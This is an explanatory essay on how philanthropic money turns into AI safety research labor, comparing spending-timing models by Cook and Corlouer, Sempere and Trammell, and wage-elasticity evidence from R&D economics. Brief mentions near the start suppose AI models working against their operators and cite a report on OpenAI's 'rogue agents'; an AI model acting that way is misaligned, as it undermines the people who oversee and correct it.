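# How money becomes AI safety research labor: wages, hiring limits and absorptive capacity

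## Money, researchers and research output: what a model has to connect

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, especially systems more capable than today's. Much of it is alignment research, which the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes as the search for ways to make AI do what people intend, without damaging side effects, while people remain able to oversee and correct it. Other researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study the internal workings of neural networks, or design safeguards that should hold even if a model works against its operators. People who study regulation, advise governments or campaign work alongside these researchers.

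AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ many AI safety researchers and pay them from company funds. Others work at universities, government institutes and nonprofits such as Redwood Research, a technical lab. The nonprofits depend heavily on philanthropy, and by far the largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune came from Facebook, provide most of its money.

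A philanthropist who wants to reduce the risk from AI has to choose how much to spend this year and how much to save. Any formal model of that choice needs a conversion function, a rule for how much research effort a given amount of spending produces and how soon. Dividing the budget by the cost of a researcher is the simplest rule, but a poor one, as the field's own figures show.

### How many people, how much money

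Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers, so every headcount depends on whom the counter includes. In September 2025, one compiler estimated the relevant staff at each of some 115 organizations and counted about 1,100 full-time equivalents, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours says in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that this may be an undercount, because the list leaves out organizations that do not brand themselves as working on AI safety. It estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks. For alignment and control alone, its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number at around 1,000.

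A good part of the disagreement comes from the counts of staff at AI companies. The 2025 list included about 105 safety staff, technical and non-technical, at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column. That is about three and a half times the earlier number, and only two or three of those people work at xAI. Different definitions probably explain some of the gap, since Mentat complains that the count doesn't define safety work. The total is somewhere between one thousand and a few thousand, and nobody can currently give a much narrower range.

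Funding leaves more of a paper trail. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by a platform for public grant proposals, gives these figures for the main philanthropic funders, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
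| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders together | about 7 | about 33 |
| Sum | about 566 | about 1,850 |

The sums are rough because some money appears twice, where one funder gives through another, and several of the 2026 entries are targets. Longview's $200 million, for instance, comes from hiring materials that the organization has since taken down. The table also omits government budgets and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. In the public sector, UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, which announced its first 60 grants and a total of £27 million, some of it from companies and foundations, including Schmidt Sciences.

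Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Manifund gets a higher figure for 2025 by adding up two whole grant funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general.

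A single commitment can also cover several years of spending. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its recent grants include $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research. The money will reach payrolls well after it appears in the commitment totals.

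Dividing the funding by the headcount does not give the cost of a researcher. Dividing $566 million by 1,100 people gives about $515,000 a head, and dividing it by 3,000 gives about $190,000, but the headcount includes company staff whose salaries are missing from the funding, and grants pay for computing time, offices and training as well as people. A planner also needs to know how much the next million dollars would add, which even a correct average would not measure. Funding and headcount also grow at different rates. Listed giving should more than triple between 2025 and 2026, whereas the 2025 count implied growth in technical staff of about 21 percent a year. Staff growth may have sped up since, but it is very unlikely to have matched the growth in giving.

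### Two conversions

Money is a stock, an amount held at a given moment, which its owner can leave invested and spend in ten years. Spending is a flow, an amount per year. Figures in TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* show how much the two can differ. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at roughly $370 billion. If the owners paid out 10 percent a year, they would spend about $37 billion a year. This projection covers all causes together and depends on what shares in the two companies are worth.

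Labor is also a flow, but of working time. Its natural unit is the number of researchers working in a given year, and an employer can buy it only as the work is done. The quantity that matters is effective research labor, meaning researcher-years adjusted for skill and for how much supervision a person needs or gives. Research output consists of results, such as a proof, a software tool or a test that a company adopts. Results accumulate over the years, as money does, but nobody can convert them back into money or working time.

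Spending becomes labor through hiring, and labor becomes output through research. These are separate conversions and either can have diminishing returns. Suppose, purely for illustration, that labor grows as annual spending to the power 0.6 and that output grows as labor to the power 0.5. Write S for annual spending, L for effective research labor and Q for yearly output, with a and b as constants:

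L = a × S^0.6

Q = b × L^0.5 = b × a^0.5 × S^0.3

The exponents multiply, so output grows as spending to the power 0.3. Doubling the budget raises labor by 52 percent and output by 23 percent. Doubling output requires about ten times the budget.

Someone who looked only at budgets and results would find the 0.3 but could not tell where it came from. The same curve appears if hiring scales perfectly (an exponent of 1) while research has steeply diminishing returns (0.3), or if hiring is very hard (0.3) while each additional researcher achieves as much as the last (1). If a training program doubled the effective labor available at every level of spending, output would rise by 41 percent in the original example, by 23 percent where research is the obstacle, and by 100 percent where hiring is the obstacle. A single "returns to spending" curve merges the two conversions, so it doesn't help a funder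 decide whether to pay for the program.

A merged curve also hides delay. Ignoring interest, a hypothetical $100 million fund would cover 400 researcher-years at an assumed $250,000 each. That could mean 40 people for ten years or 400 people for one. Both plans cost the same, but the one-year plan requires finding 400 suitable people at once, at unchanged salaries, and having them do useful work from the first month.

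### The timing question

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord asked when an hour of work against an existential risk is worth most. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

Ord calls his reason for waiting nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help, so early work may address the wrong risk, or a problem that others would have solved anyway. He also gives several reasons to start early. A change of direction helps more the sooner it comes (course setting), and so does a lasting gain in skill or organization (self-improvement). Early labor can produce more labor later (growth). Ord thinks one hour spent recruiting people to a cause could well yield a hundred hours of later work. Some research also can't start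 until earlier research is finished (serial depth). He is least sure of this last reason, noting that examples from business suggest a time scale of a couple of years at most.

Ord finds it plausible that specific research done immediately has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that early work on growth or direction is worth ten times as much. He therefore favored building up general resources first and leaving most of the specialist research for later decades. He based that advice on surveys in which the median expert expected roughly human-level AI around 2040 or 2050. Coefficient Giving now plans for the possibility of transformative AI within a few years. That would leave no time for most of the slow compounding in Ord's argument, which weakens his schedule more than his categories.

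Ord counts money among the flexible resources that early labor can build up. In one of his examples, an early hour of labor earns money that can be invested, grow by a few percent a year in real terms, and buy twice as much labor after two or three decades. This requires the later labor to be available at about today's price, however many other funders are also trying to hire.

A similar shortcut appears in Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He compared work aimed at AI arriving within two decades ("soon") with work aimed at AI arriving in the five decades after that ("later"). When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he argued, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total resources devoted to it, so one extra unit is worth an amount proportional to 1 divided by that total. The relative value of work on the early scenario is then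 a product of three ratios:

value(soon) / value(later) = [p(soon) / p(later)] × [n(soon) / n(later)] × [r(later) / r(soon)]

Here p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant present work would be to it, and r is the total of resources it will receive before the deadline. Median guesses from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which makes work on the early scenario about 3.3 times as valuable. (In a variant where present work attracts future work in proportion, the later scenario came out ahead by about half.)

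Cotton-Barratt lets the reader count r in either dollars or researcher-years, but the choice changes the result if the hiring exponent is 0.6, as in the example above. Ten times the dollars would then buy only about four times the researcher-years. An extra dollar would be worth 3.3 times as much on the early scenario, but an extra researcher-year only 1.3 times as much, so a donor and a researcher using the same model would get noticeably different advice. This is acceptable for his purpose, because the guesses for that ratio ran from 1.4 to 30, a far wider spread than the choice of unit creates. It is a bigger problem for a plan that sets a budget year by year, because making such a plan involves predicting how many researcher-years the money will buy.

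### What stands between a budget and a staff

In explaining its expansion, Coefficient Giving mentions several of the obstacles: the higher salaries needed to compete for talent, the calendar time organizations need to hire, and too few people to work on promising projects. Each has a counterpart in economics or management.

Pay rises when funders want more researchers than the going rate attracts. The labor supply elasticity is the percentage rise in available researchers when pay rises by one percent. The marginal cost of a researcher is the rise in total payroll when one more joins, which can exceed the newcomer's salary if existing staff must get raises too. Changing the size of a staff quickly adds an adjustment cost to the cost of employing it. An organization also has a hiring cap, the yearly growth rate above which it loses quality. Junior researchers need supervision, so the number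 of senior people sets a field's mentoring capacity. Grantmakers, managers and founders are also scarce, which limits absorptive capacity, the most money a field can use in a year before further grants fall below the funder's standard. A funder can save an unspent dollar for next year but not an unused year of a researcher's time. Some of these limits may loosen as funders buy AI labor, which is research done by AI systems that a lab pays for as computing time or model access.

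## How published models turn spending into research

The simplest published models leave out all of these obstacles. One modeller asked whether short AI timelines make safety spending more urgent. In the model, a donor starts with a fixed sum and decides once a decade how much to spend on research, while the rest earns investment returns. At some unknown date, somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. If the research finished by then exceeds an unknown threshold, the donor can enjoy the remaining money, and if it doesn't, everyone dies. The modeller assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, and admits this is unrealistic.

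With a median AGI date of 2050, the donor's optimal spending peaks at about 3 percent of capital a year. If the median is ten years away, the donor should spend 5 percent a year for the first decade. If it is a century away, the donor should spend nothing for fifty years, then about 1 percent a year. These rates are low partly because the donor values leftover money. In an earlier version of the model, where only survival counted, the best plan was to spend a much larger share each decade, and sometimes everything that remained. Changing what the donor values doesn't change how money becomes research, so two models can use the same conversion function and still produce very different spending rates.

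### Research as something money buys directly

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a much more detailed model, with around 40 adjustable inputs. A single funder controls all the money that the effective altruism community has earmarked for AI risk. (Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers.) Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. The aim is to maximize the probability that AGI goes well. Two equations describe the money and the research:

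dM/dt = r × M − x_R − x_I

dR/dt = x_R^η × R^α + λ × R

M is the funder's money and r is its growth rate. x_R and x_I are yearly spending on research and influence. R is the accumulated stock of research. The exponent η (eta) controls how quickly returns to research spending diminish within a year. The exponent α (alpha) controls whether existing research makes new research cheaper or more expensive, and λ (lambda) is the yearly rate at which old research gains or loses value. Influence follows a similar equation, with an extra term for competition from others who want to sway the same developers.

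Cook guessed that η is 0.3, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.6. At that value, doubling research spending immediately makes the stock grow 1.23 times as fast. The equation has no term for advertising a job, waiting for someone to finish a degree, or training them.

Cook explains his guess of 0.3 for the exponent η by its implication that the best 20 percent of spending produces about 60 percent of the results. On that reading, η describes how unequal research projects are, rather than limits on hiring. A funder pays for the best projects first, and each further dollar goes to a weaker one. Cook says of his rough inputs, "I've spent at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more." For better estimates, he suggests looking at votes on the Alignment Forum (a website for alignment research), citations, or estimates of what individual researchers produce. These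 would all measure the spread in quality among people who are already working, but not what happens when a lab tries to double its staff, so even a perfect estimate of this kind could be too optimistic about a larger budget.

The stock R combines technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models in one number. Cook and Corlouer measure it in units of effort, adjusted for quality and for whether the work is still relevant. This merges the conversion of spending to labor with the conversion of labor to output. It also means that people and papers lose value at the same rate. Cook sets λ at −0.03, which gives research a half-life of about 23 years. That rate of decay may be reasonable for a theorem, but it is slow for researchers, who can change jobs in any year.

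An exponent below 1 does make spending less productive when it is concentrated in a short period. With α at 0 and no depreciation, spending $10 million a year for ten years produces about five times as much research as spending $100 million in one year. But the loss depends only on the size of each year's budget, not on the previous year's. Budgets of $10 million, $20 million, $40 million and $80 million in four successive years add exactly as much research as the same budgets in reverse order. In practice the two plans are very different, because the second requires hiring a large staff immediately and then dismissing most of it.

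The existing field affects the productivity of new money only through α. Cook and Corlouer give reasons for either sign. A larger body of research might divide the problem into parts that more people can work on, and it might attract better talent. But newcomers would have more to read before they could contribute, and progress could come to depend on a few problems that only a few people can solve. Cook is unsure which effect is stronger and sets α to 0, with an interval from −1.5 to 1. When Cook and Corlouer tried 0.5 and −0.5, the best plan in both cases was to spend faster than at 0. They had expected this for 0.5 but not for −0.5, and left the explanation for later work.

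### What the headline rates would require

Cook and Corlouer tentatively conclude that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital each year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35 percent, compared with the 3 percent at most that they estimate the community was spending. Their approximate averages for 2022 to 2030, as a percentage of capital per year, are:

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median AGI date 2030 | Median AGI date 2040 | Median AGI date 2050 |
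|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25 | 18 | 15 |
| Medium | 30 | 12 | 10 |
| Hard | 35 | 8 | 5 to 6.5 |

About half of the spending goes to research in each case. The averages use a single best guess for each input. When Cook instead drew nearly all the inputs at random from ranges, the best constant rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8 percent until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. Accounting for uncertainty about the inputs therefore lowers the recommended rate far below 35 percent, though it is still higher than what the community was spending.

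The 35 percent case shows how much the model depends on its conversion function. Cook put the starting capital at $4 billion, so 35 percent is $1.4 billion a year, with around $700 million of it for research. At the illustrative $250,000 per researcher-year used earlier, that would pay for 2,800 people. Three years after the essay, the whole field had about 600 technical researchers, according to the September 2025 count. Some of the $700 million could have gone to computing instead, but most of those 2,800 safety researchers did not exist in 2022. The equation leaves out this shortage, because spending x_R always yields x_R^0.3.

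The optimal plan's advantage over ordinary behavior is uncertain. Cook and Corlouer give a gain of 15 to 50 percent over a naive projection of the community's spending, but the copy of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* on the forum LessWrong gives 5 to 35 percent. In the essay's grid of nine cases, the gains range from 1.6 to 39 percent, which Cook and Corlouer describe as lower bounds. The gains are in the probability of success, discounted for other catastrophes that might come first.

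The funding estimate aged badly too. It drew on a total of $32.3 billion for the effective altruism community, of which $17 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks after the essay came out. In the model, halving the starting money lowers the discounted probability of success from 0.32 to 0.22, and multiplying it by ten raises it to 0.67. (The model also has an optional "fire alarm", a last burst of spending when AGI is visibly close. A critic found an error in how that part handles units of money, but the main results leave it switched off.)

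Cook and Corlouer acknowledge their model's most important gap, which is that it holds returns to spending constant over time. Real funders seem short of vetting capacity and of projects that could absorb large sums well. Cook and Corlouer expect returns to diminish less steeply in future, because grantmakers can start new projects and add capacity. They mention that the model could let η change over time, or make returns depend on how much the funder spent the year before. The second change would introduce something close to an adjustment cost. They adopted neither because the model already had so many inputs that it was difficult to use and solve.

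With η held constant, the model lets funders change the size of the research budget but not spend money on raising η. Suppose a grant to train grantmakers could raise η from 0.3 to 0.45, the more favorable of the values that Cook and Corlouer tested. Doubling the research budget would then multiply research growth by 1.37 instead of 1.23. A funder with that option should spend early on grantmakers and new organizations, and might do well to hold back some of the research budget until they are ready.

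### Capacity that grows until someone uses it

In an appendix, Cook and Corlouer describe an alternate model in which the funder holds a stock of capacity made up of skills, people, trust, some kinds of knowledge, and money. Unused capacity grows by 40 percent a year at first and eventually by 20 percent. The funder can also do what Cook and Corlouer call "crunching", which is using up capacity on things that help immediately but soon lose their value, such as applying safety ideas to current AI systems or calling in favors from developers and policymakers.

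Crunching has the same diminishing returns as before, with an exponent of 0.3. Its results fade at a rate of 0.5 a year, so about 61 percent of their value remains after one year and 37 percent after two. The probability of success depends on how much of this perishable work is in place when AGI arrives. A funder therefore wants to have a large stock built up and in heavy use when AGI arrives, but doesn't know when that will be.

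In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, the best plan uses at most about 3 percent of capacity a year in the near term if the median AGI date is 2040 or 2050, and between 5 and 10 percent if it is 2030. In every case the heaviest use comes after the single most likely date for AGI. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the paper found this "super counterintuitive" and wondered whether it was an argument against the model.

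The result follows from the growth rates. At 40 percent a year, capacity grows more than fivefold in five years. Waiting is worthwhile even past the most likely date for AGI, as long as capacity grows faster than the yearly chance of AGI falls. Cook and Corlouer add that their timeline curve assigns very little probability to AGI in the next few years, and that a higher probability for those years would mean heavier use at the start.

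The result therefore depends on whether capacity can grow that fast. The 2025 headcount implied growth of about 21 percent a year in technical staff, near the model's eventual rate and about half its initial one. Skill and trust might grow faster than headcount, but nobody has measured either. Unlike the main model, in which a funder can buy research labor instantly, the alternate model limits how fast existing people and skills can produce new ones. However, it has no way for a funder to buy research labor or raise that rate by paying more, because it puts money in the same stock as everything else.

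Another difficulty is that the model assumes crunching destroys capacity. A policymaker's favor may be used up once it is called in, but a researcher who spends a year testing an AI model for dangerous behavior can still work the next year, and has probably learned something. The field instead loses the year that person could have spent training others.

This problem came up when a reader asked the modeller who assumed instant conversion how the results would change if labor, not money, were the scarce resource. The modeller replied that a movement can't save labor as it saves money, but can put its present labor into recruiting, which resembles investing. The modeller's example was a movement with 1 percent of the labor it would need, a 20 percent yearly return on recruiting, and a median AGI date of 2050. In that example, the best plan put everyone into building capacity until 2050 and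 then about 30 percent of each decade's labor into research.

That calculation treated labor as used up once spent, like money. The modeller therefore tried a correction in which researchers remain available after doing research (or drop out at perhaps 3 percent a year), while labor spent on building capacity still grows by 20 percent. The resulting plan was almost the same, with three decades of capacity building, about 30 percent of labor on research from 2050 to 2080, and almost nothing but capacity building after that. The modeller was unsure that the correction was right.

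If recruiting returns 20 percent a year, a workforce of 1,000 grows to about 237,000 in thirty years. The new people would be trained by colleagues who had spent their careers recruiting and had never done research. In almost any model, growth that fast makes it optimal to delay research. A usable version would need the return to fall as the movement grows.

### Recruits need recruiters

Nuño Sempere wrote a series of drafts on social movements, mainly effective altruism, that treat money and people as separate stocks. Sempere (2020), *Research and Movement Building for Utility Maximizers*, first models research alone. Each year's addition to the stock of research is proportional to research spending to the power 0.5, which he justifies by saying that nine women can't make a baby in a month. Doubling the research budget therefore multiplies the yearly addition by 1.41, compared with 1.23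 in Cook's model. With Sempere's example values, the movement devotes about 26 percent of its spending to research, but he warns that the true exponent might be much lower. This equation includes money but not people. He adds people when he models the movement's growth, but leaves research out of that model.

The later draft, Sempere (2021), in *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements*, has one equation for money and one for members:

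dK/dt = r × K − k₁ − k₂ + w × L × (1 − l₁ − l₂)

dL/dt = −d × L + β × [k₂^λ × (l₂ × L)^(1−λ)]^δ

K is the movement's capital, which grows at the rate r. It pays for direct work (k₁) and recruiting (k₂). L is the number of members. A fraction l₁ of them do direct work, a fraction l₂ recruit, and the rest earn money for the movement at the wage w. Members die or lose interest at the rate d, which Sempere sets at 5 percent a year. β is how easy recruiting is. λ is the weight of money in recruiting, as opposed to recruiters' time, and is unrelated to Cook and Corlouer's λ. The exponent δ (delta) sets how fast returns diminish when both inputs grow together. Both w and β can change with the economy.

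In Sempere's numerical examples, λ is 0.5 and δ is 0.44, so money and recruiters' time each have an exponent of 0.22. Doubling the recruiting budget alone brings in 1.16 times as many people, and doubling the number of recruiters as well brings in 1.36 times as many. Doubling recruitment with money alone would take about 23 times the budget. Sempere suggested that a team of five could recruit about five people a year on $20,000. With a thousand times that budget, $20 million, the same team would recruit fewer than five times as many people under his equation.

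Sempere did not get these strong diminishing returns from data. His solution works only if the best recruiting budget grows more slowly than the return on capital. Otherwise the movement could always do better by borrowing more to recruit and repaying the debt from the recruits' later earnings, so no best plan exists. With his other values (a 6 percent return, wages rising 3 percent a year, recruiting getting 1 percent easier), the condition holds only if δ is below about 0.444. His 0.44 is just under that limit, and an example in the 2020 draft used 0.5, which is above it. A field planning for ten years doesn't need a solution that holds over an infinite horizon, and the true exponent for AI safety could be above or below the limit.

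His first theorem supplies a check that a movement can run without solving anything. If direct work combines money and labor in the same way as recruiting does, then on the best path

[(1 − λ₁) / λ₁] × (k₁ / l₁) = [(1 − λ) / λ] × (k₂ / l₂)

where λ₁ is the weight of money in direct work. When both weights are 0.5, the movement should spend as much per recruiter as per direct worker. For instance, a movement with 100 direct workers and $10 million for their projects should give 20 recruiters $2 million. If it gives them $500,000, it could gain by moving money or people. The reasoning runs through the members who earn money: one more of them should add as much by donating as by doing either job in person. Passing this test doesn't prove that a plan is optimal, because the rule constrains the ratio of money to people in each activity and leaves the totals open. It also presupposes that members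 can switch freely between jobs, which for experienced alignment researchers and fundraisers is doubtful.

### Unlimited outside hiring, and a ceiling without it

In the 2021 draft, l₁ and l₂ may add up to more than 1. Sempere interprets this as hiring outsiders, whom the movement can employ in any number at the going wage (an infinite elasticity of labor supply). Doubling the payroll then doubles the number of direct workers, and the diminishing returns in recruiting apply only to members.

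In Sempere's model, an outsider can always do a member's job at the going wage, so a new member is worth only the wages that the movement saves. Sempere proves that the best recruiting budget doesn't depend on how much money the movement starts with. He tentatively explains that the movement should recruit until the return falls to that on ordinary investments, which happens at the same point for rich and poor movements. A large donation would therefore add nothing to recruiting and go mostly to outside hires. The logic is sound for work that many people on the labor market can already do, such as accounting or routine software engineering. It fails for a specialty with perhaps a thousand practitioners, where one more trained person is worth more than the salary because the employer can't simply hire another.

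Sempere had simulated the model in the autumn of 2020, starting with $10 billion. He gives the initial membership as 10,000 in his equations but 100,000 in his prose and in the appendix code. At his assumed $2,000 in donations per member, donations would total $20 million or $200 million a year. In the simulation, nearly everyone begins by earning money, because wages grow more slowly than investments and a dollar saved early is worth more. Membership dips slightly and then grows exponentially. The share doing direct work climbs to about 40 percent over the first thousand years and then slowly declines.

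Sempere simulated up to 10,000 years and compared the movement he had in mind with the major religions. He left out existential risk, and noted that including it might favor less patient plans. People worried about AI in the next decade can't use his schedule, but they can still use his recruitment equation, because recruiting takes recruiters' time as well as money over any horizon.

Sempere later produced a more general version with his mentor, the economist Philip Trammell. *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere and Trammell, 2021) compares a movement that can hire outsiders and have members earn money for it with one that can do neither. It also changes the recruitment function so that money is a poorer substitute for recruiters' time. In this version, if the movement is patient enough, its membership levels off while its capital keeps growing.

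A toy case in the discussion of their model shows why. Give the movement unlimited money, and suppose that yearly recruitment rises with the logarithm of the number of recruiters while a fixed percentage of members leave:

dL/dt = log(L) − d × L

Losses grow in proportion to membership, while recruitment rises more and more slowly as membership grows, so the two eventually balance. If 5 percent of members leave each year, membership levels off at about 90, though this number isn't realistic because the toy equation omits the necessary constants. More money can't raise this ceiling, because the equation already assumes unlimited money. If recruitment instead follows the square root of money times recruiters' time, there is no ceiling, and a rich enough movement can keep growing. Sempere and Trammell recognize that which curve fits real movements is an empirical question, and they don't try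 to settle it.

Trammell argued in 2020 that earning money to donate would keep its value, since the ratio of money to people in effective altruism should fluctuate without any trend. In the new model, capital outgrows labor over the long run, and he and his coauthor concluded that his argument had been wrong. AI safety in 2026 looks like the model's long run, since giving is growing much faster than staff. The two caution that the model treats all members as identical and leaves out research that makes later work more effective. It also leaves out any effect of the movement's work on existential risk, and reducing that risk is the purpose of AI safety spending.

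### The same increase in each model

By Manifund's figures, listed giving will grow 3.3-fold between 2025 and 2026. If research spending rose in proportion, the models would give different results. If money turns into research instantly, research also rises 3.3-fold. In Cook and Corlouer's main model, the stock of research grows 1.43 times as fast, with a range of 1.13 to 2.04 across Cook's interval for η. In Sempere's model, a payroll 3.3 times as large pays for 3.3 times as many outside hires, but a recruiting budget 3.3 times as large brings in only 1.3 times as many new members if the number of recruiters stays the same. In the version with a ceiling and no outside hiring, the extra recruiting money might have almost no effect.

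The models also differ in which frictions they contain:

| Friction | Cook and Corlouer, main model | Cook and Corlouer, alternate model | Sempere | Sempere and Trammell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further spending in the same year achieves less | Yes, exponent 0.3 | Yes, for capacity used | For recruiting, not for outside hiring | For recruiting |
| New people take up existing people's time | Only through α, set to 0 | Roughly: capacity grows from capacity | Yes, in recruiting | Yes, in recruiting |
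| Newcomers need training | Only through α, set to 0 | Roughly: skills are part of capacity | No | No |
| Sudden changes in staff cost extra | No | No, but growth has a fixed rate | No | No |
| Grantmakers run out of time | Acknowledged, left out | No | No | No |
| The funder's own hiring raises pay | No | No | No | No |
| AI systems do some of the research | Only by workaround | Only by workaround | No | No |

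The omission of training matters more than the table suggests. In Sempere's model, recruiters have to find and persuade people, but anyone who joins is fully productive the same day. In technical research, training a newcomer often takes far more of a senior person's time than recruiting them did. A model that counts only recruiting time will therefore overestimate how many newcomers a small field can take on.

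Only Sempere's two models include wages explicitly. In both, wages rise with the wider economy, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many people the movement hires. That is a fair assumption for a small employer in a large labor market, but much less plausible for funders who plan to triple their spending in a field of a few thousand people while AI companies bid for the same researchers.

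## Rising wages: how much of a larger budget goes to pay

When funders who already support much of a field want more researchers, they usually have to offer higher salaries, and the people already working there will want them too. The size of the effect depends on the labor supply elasticity. Write ε (epsilon) for it, so that a 1 percent rise in pay attracts ε percent more researchers, and write w for yearly pay, L for the number of researchers and B for the budget. In the simplest case ε is constant, everyone earns the same, and the whole budget is payroll:

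L = A × w^ε

B = w × L

The constant A stands for everything else that affects supply, such as how many people have the right training. The first equation gives w = (L / A)^(1/ε). Putting this into the second gives B = A^(−1/ε) × L^(1 + 1/ε), so labor grows as B^(ε/(1+ε)) and pay grows as B^(1/(1+ε)). Differentiating B gives the marginal cost of a researcher:

dB/dL = w × (1 + 1/ε)

Suppose that ε is 0.5 and a field employs 100 researchers at $300,000 each, a payroll of $30 million. One more researcher is 1 percent more labor, which takes 2 percent higher pay. The newcomer costs about $300,000 and the other 100 get raises of $6,000 each, so the hire adds about $900,000 a year to the payroll. Doubling the payroll to $60 million buys 126 researchers at about $476,000, which is 26 percent more labor at 59 percent higher pay. Other elasticities give very different results:

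| Elasticity ε | Extra labor from doubling the budget | Rise in pay | Yearly cost of one more hire at a $300,000 wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12% | 78% | $1,800,000 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% | $900,000 |
| 1 | 41% | 41% | $600,000 |
| 2 | 59% | 26% | $450,000 |
| 5 | 78% | 12% | $360,000 |

If rising wages were the only friction, Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3 on research spending would imply a labor supply elasticity of about 0.43 (0.3 divided by 0.7). If the exponent describes only the unequal quality of projects, as Cook intended, and labor supply has an elasticity of 0.5, the combined exponent is 0.1 (0.3 times one third), and doubling the budget would increase the rate of research by only 7 percent.

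Real budgets also cover computing and offices, whose prices don't depend on how many researchers a lab hires. If these add $300,000 per researcher, doubling the total budget at an elasticity of 0.5 pays for 38 percent more researchers and raises their pay by 90 percent.

The lab that hires pays for only some of the raises. If a lab that employs ten of the 100 researchers hires one more, and other employers keep all their staff, its costs rise by $360,000. Its competitors pay the other $540,000. Hiring can therefore seem fairly cheap to a single lab, while a philanthropist who funds most of the labs pays nearly the full $900,000.

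### What happened when governments bought more research

The best-known evidence comes from US public spending on research and development (R&D). In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee pointed out that most R&D spending goes to salaries. He used the Current Population Survey, a US government household survey, to examine how the wages of scientists and engineers changed with federal R&D spending between 1968 and 1994.

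When federal funding rose, pay rose significantly, most of all in occupations close to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (Forbes ASAP, 1999), an article about the study, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers also gained, but mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers did not. A general boom in technical pay probably doesn't explain the increases, because engineers in fields with little defense work didn't get them.

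Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what R&D policy achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. If an estimate is 50 percent too high, the true effect is two-thirds of it, and if it is 30 percent too high, the true effect is about 77 percent. Treating those fractions as the exponent ε/(1+ε) gives an elasticity between 2 and 3.3. This is a rough translation, because R&D spending isn't all payroll, but it is far milder than the case of 0.5. (Forbes ASAP reported that most of the money went to higher salaries. Goolsbee's own summary has only "a significant fraction".)

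An elasticity of 2 or 3 seems to contradict Goolsbee's description of the supply of R&D workers as quite inelastic. David and Hall (2000), in *Heart of Darkness*, built a small model that helps to reconcile the two. A fixed number of researchers work either for the government or for private firms. When the public budget grows, pay rises, and firms give up staff until their last researcher is worth the new wage. In slightly different notation from David and Hall's, a 1 percent larger public budget raises pay by this percentage:

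1 / (1 + k × P/G)

Let P be the number of private researchers, G the number of public ones, and k the percentage by which firms cut their research staff when pay rises by 1 percent. For the government, the elasticity ε in the earlier formula for pay, 1/(1+ε), is then k × P/G, even though the total supply of researchers is fixed. If the two sectors are the same size and k is 2, the elasticity is 2, in line with Goolsbee's numbers. The government gets its extra researchers at a tolerable wage, but all of them come from private firms. Goolsbee also thought that public money displaces private research, because firms without federal support have to match the higher pay.

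Later studies mostly imply smaller wage effects. *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited* (Wolff and Reinthaler, 2008) used data from a panel of rich countries and found that subsidies raised business research spending by roughly 20 percent more than research employment. In the working-paper version, the gap was 20 to 30 percent. If pay explains the whole gap, the elasticity is between about 3.3 and 5.

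Lokshin and Mohnen (2013), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, studied a Dutch tax scheme that covered part of firms' R&D wage costs between 1997 and 2004. When the covered fraction rose by 10 percent, R&D pay rose by 2 percent in the short run and 2.4 percent in the long run. New entrants apparently didn't erode the raise over time, although one would expect them to. The paper's model assumes firms share gains with their workers, so the lasting raise may come more from bargaining than from a shortage of researchers.

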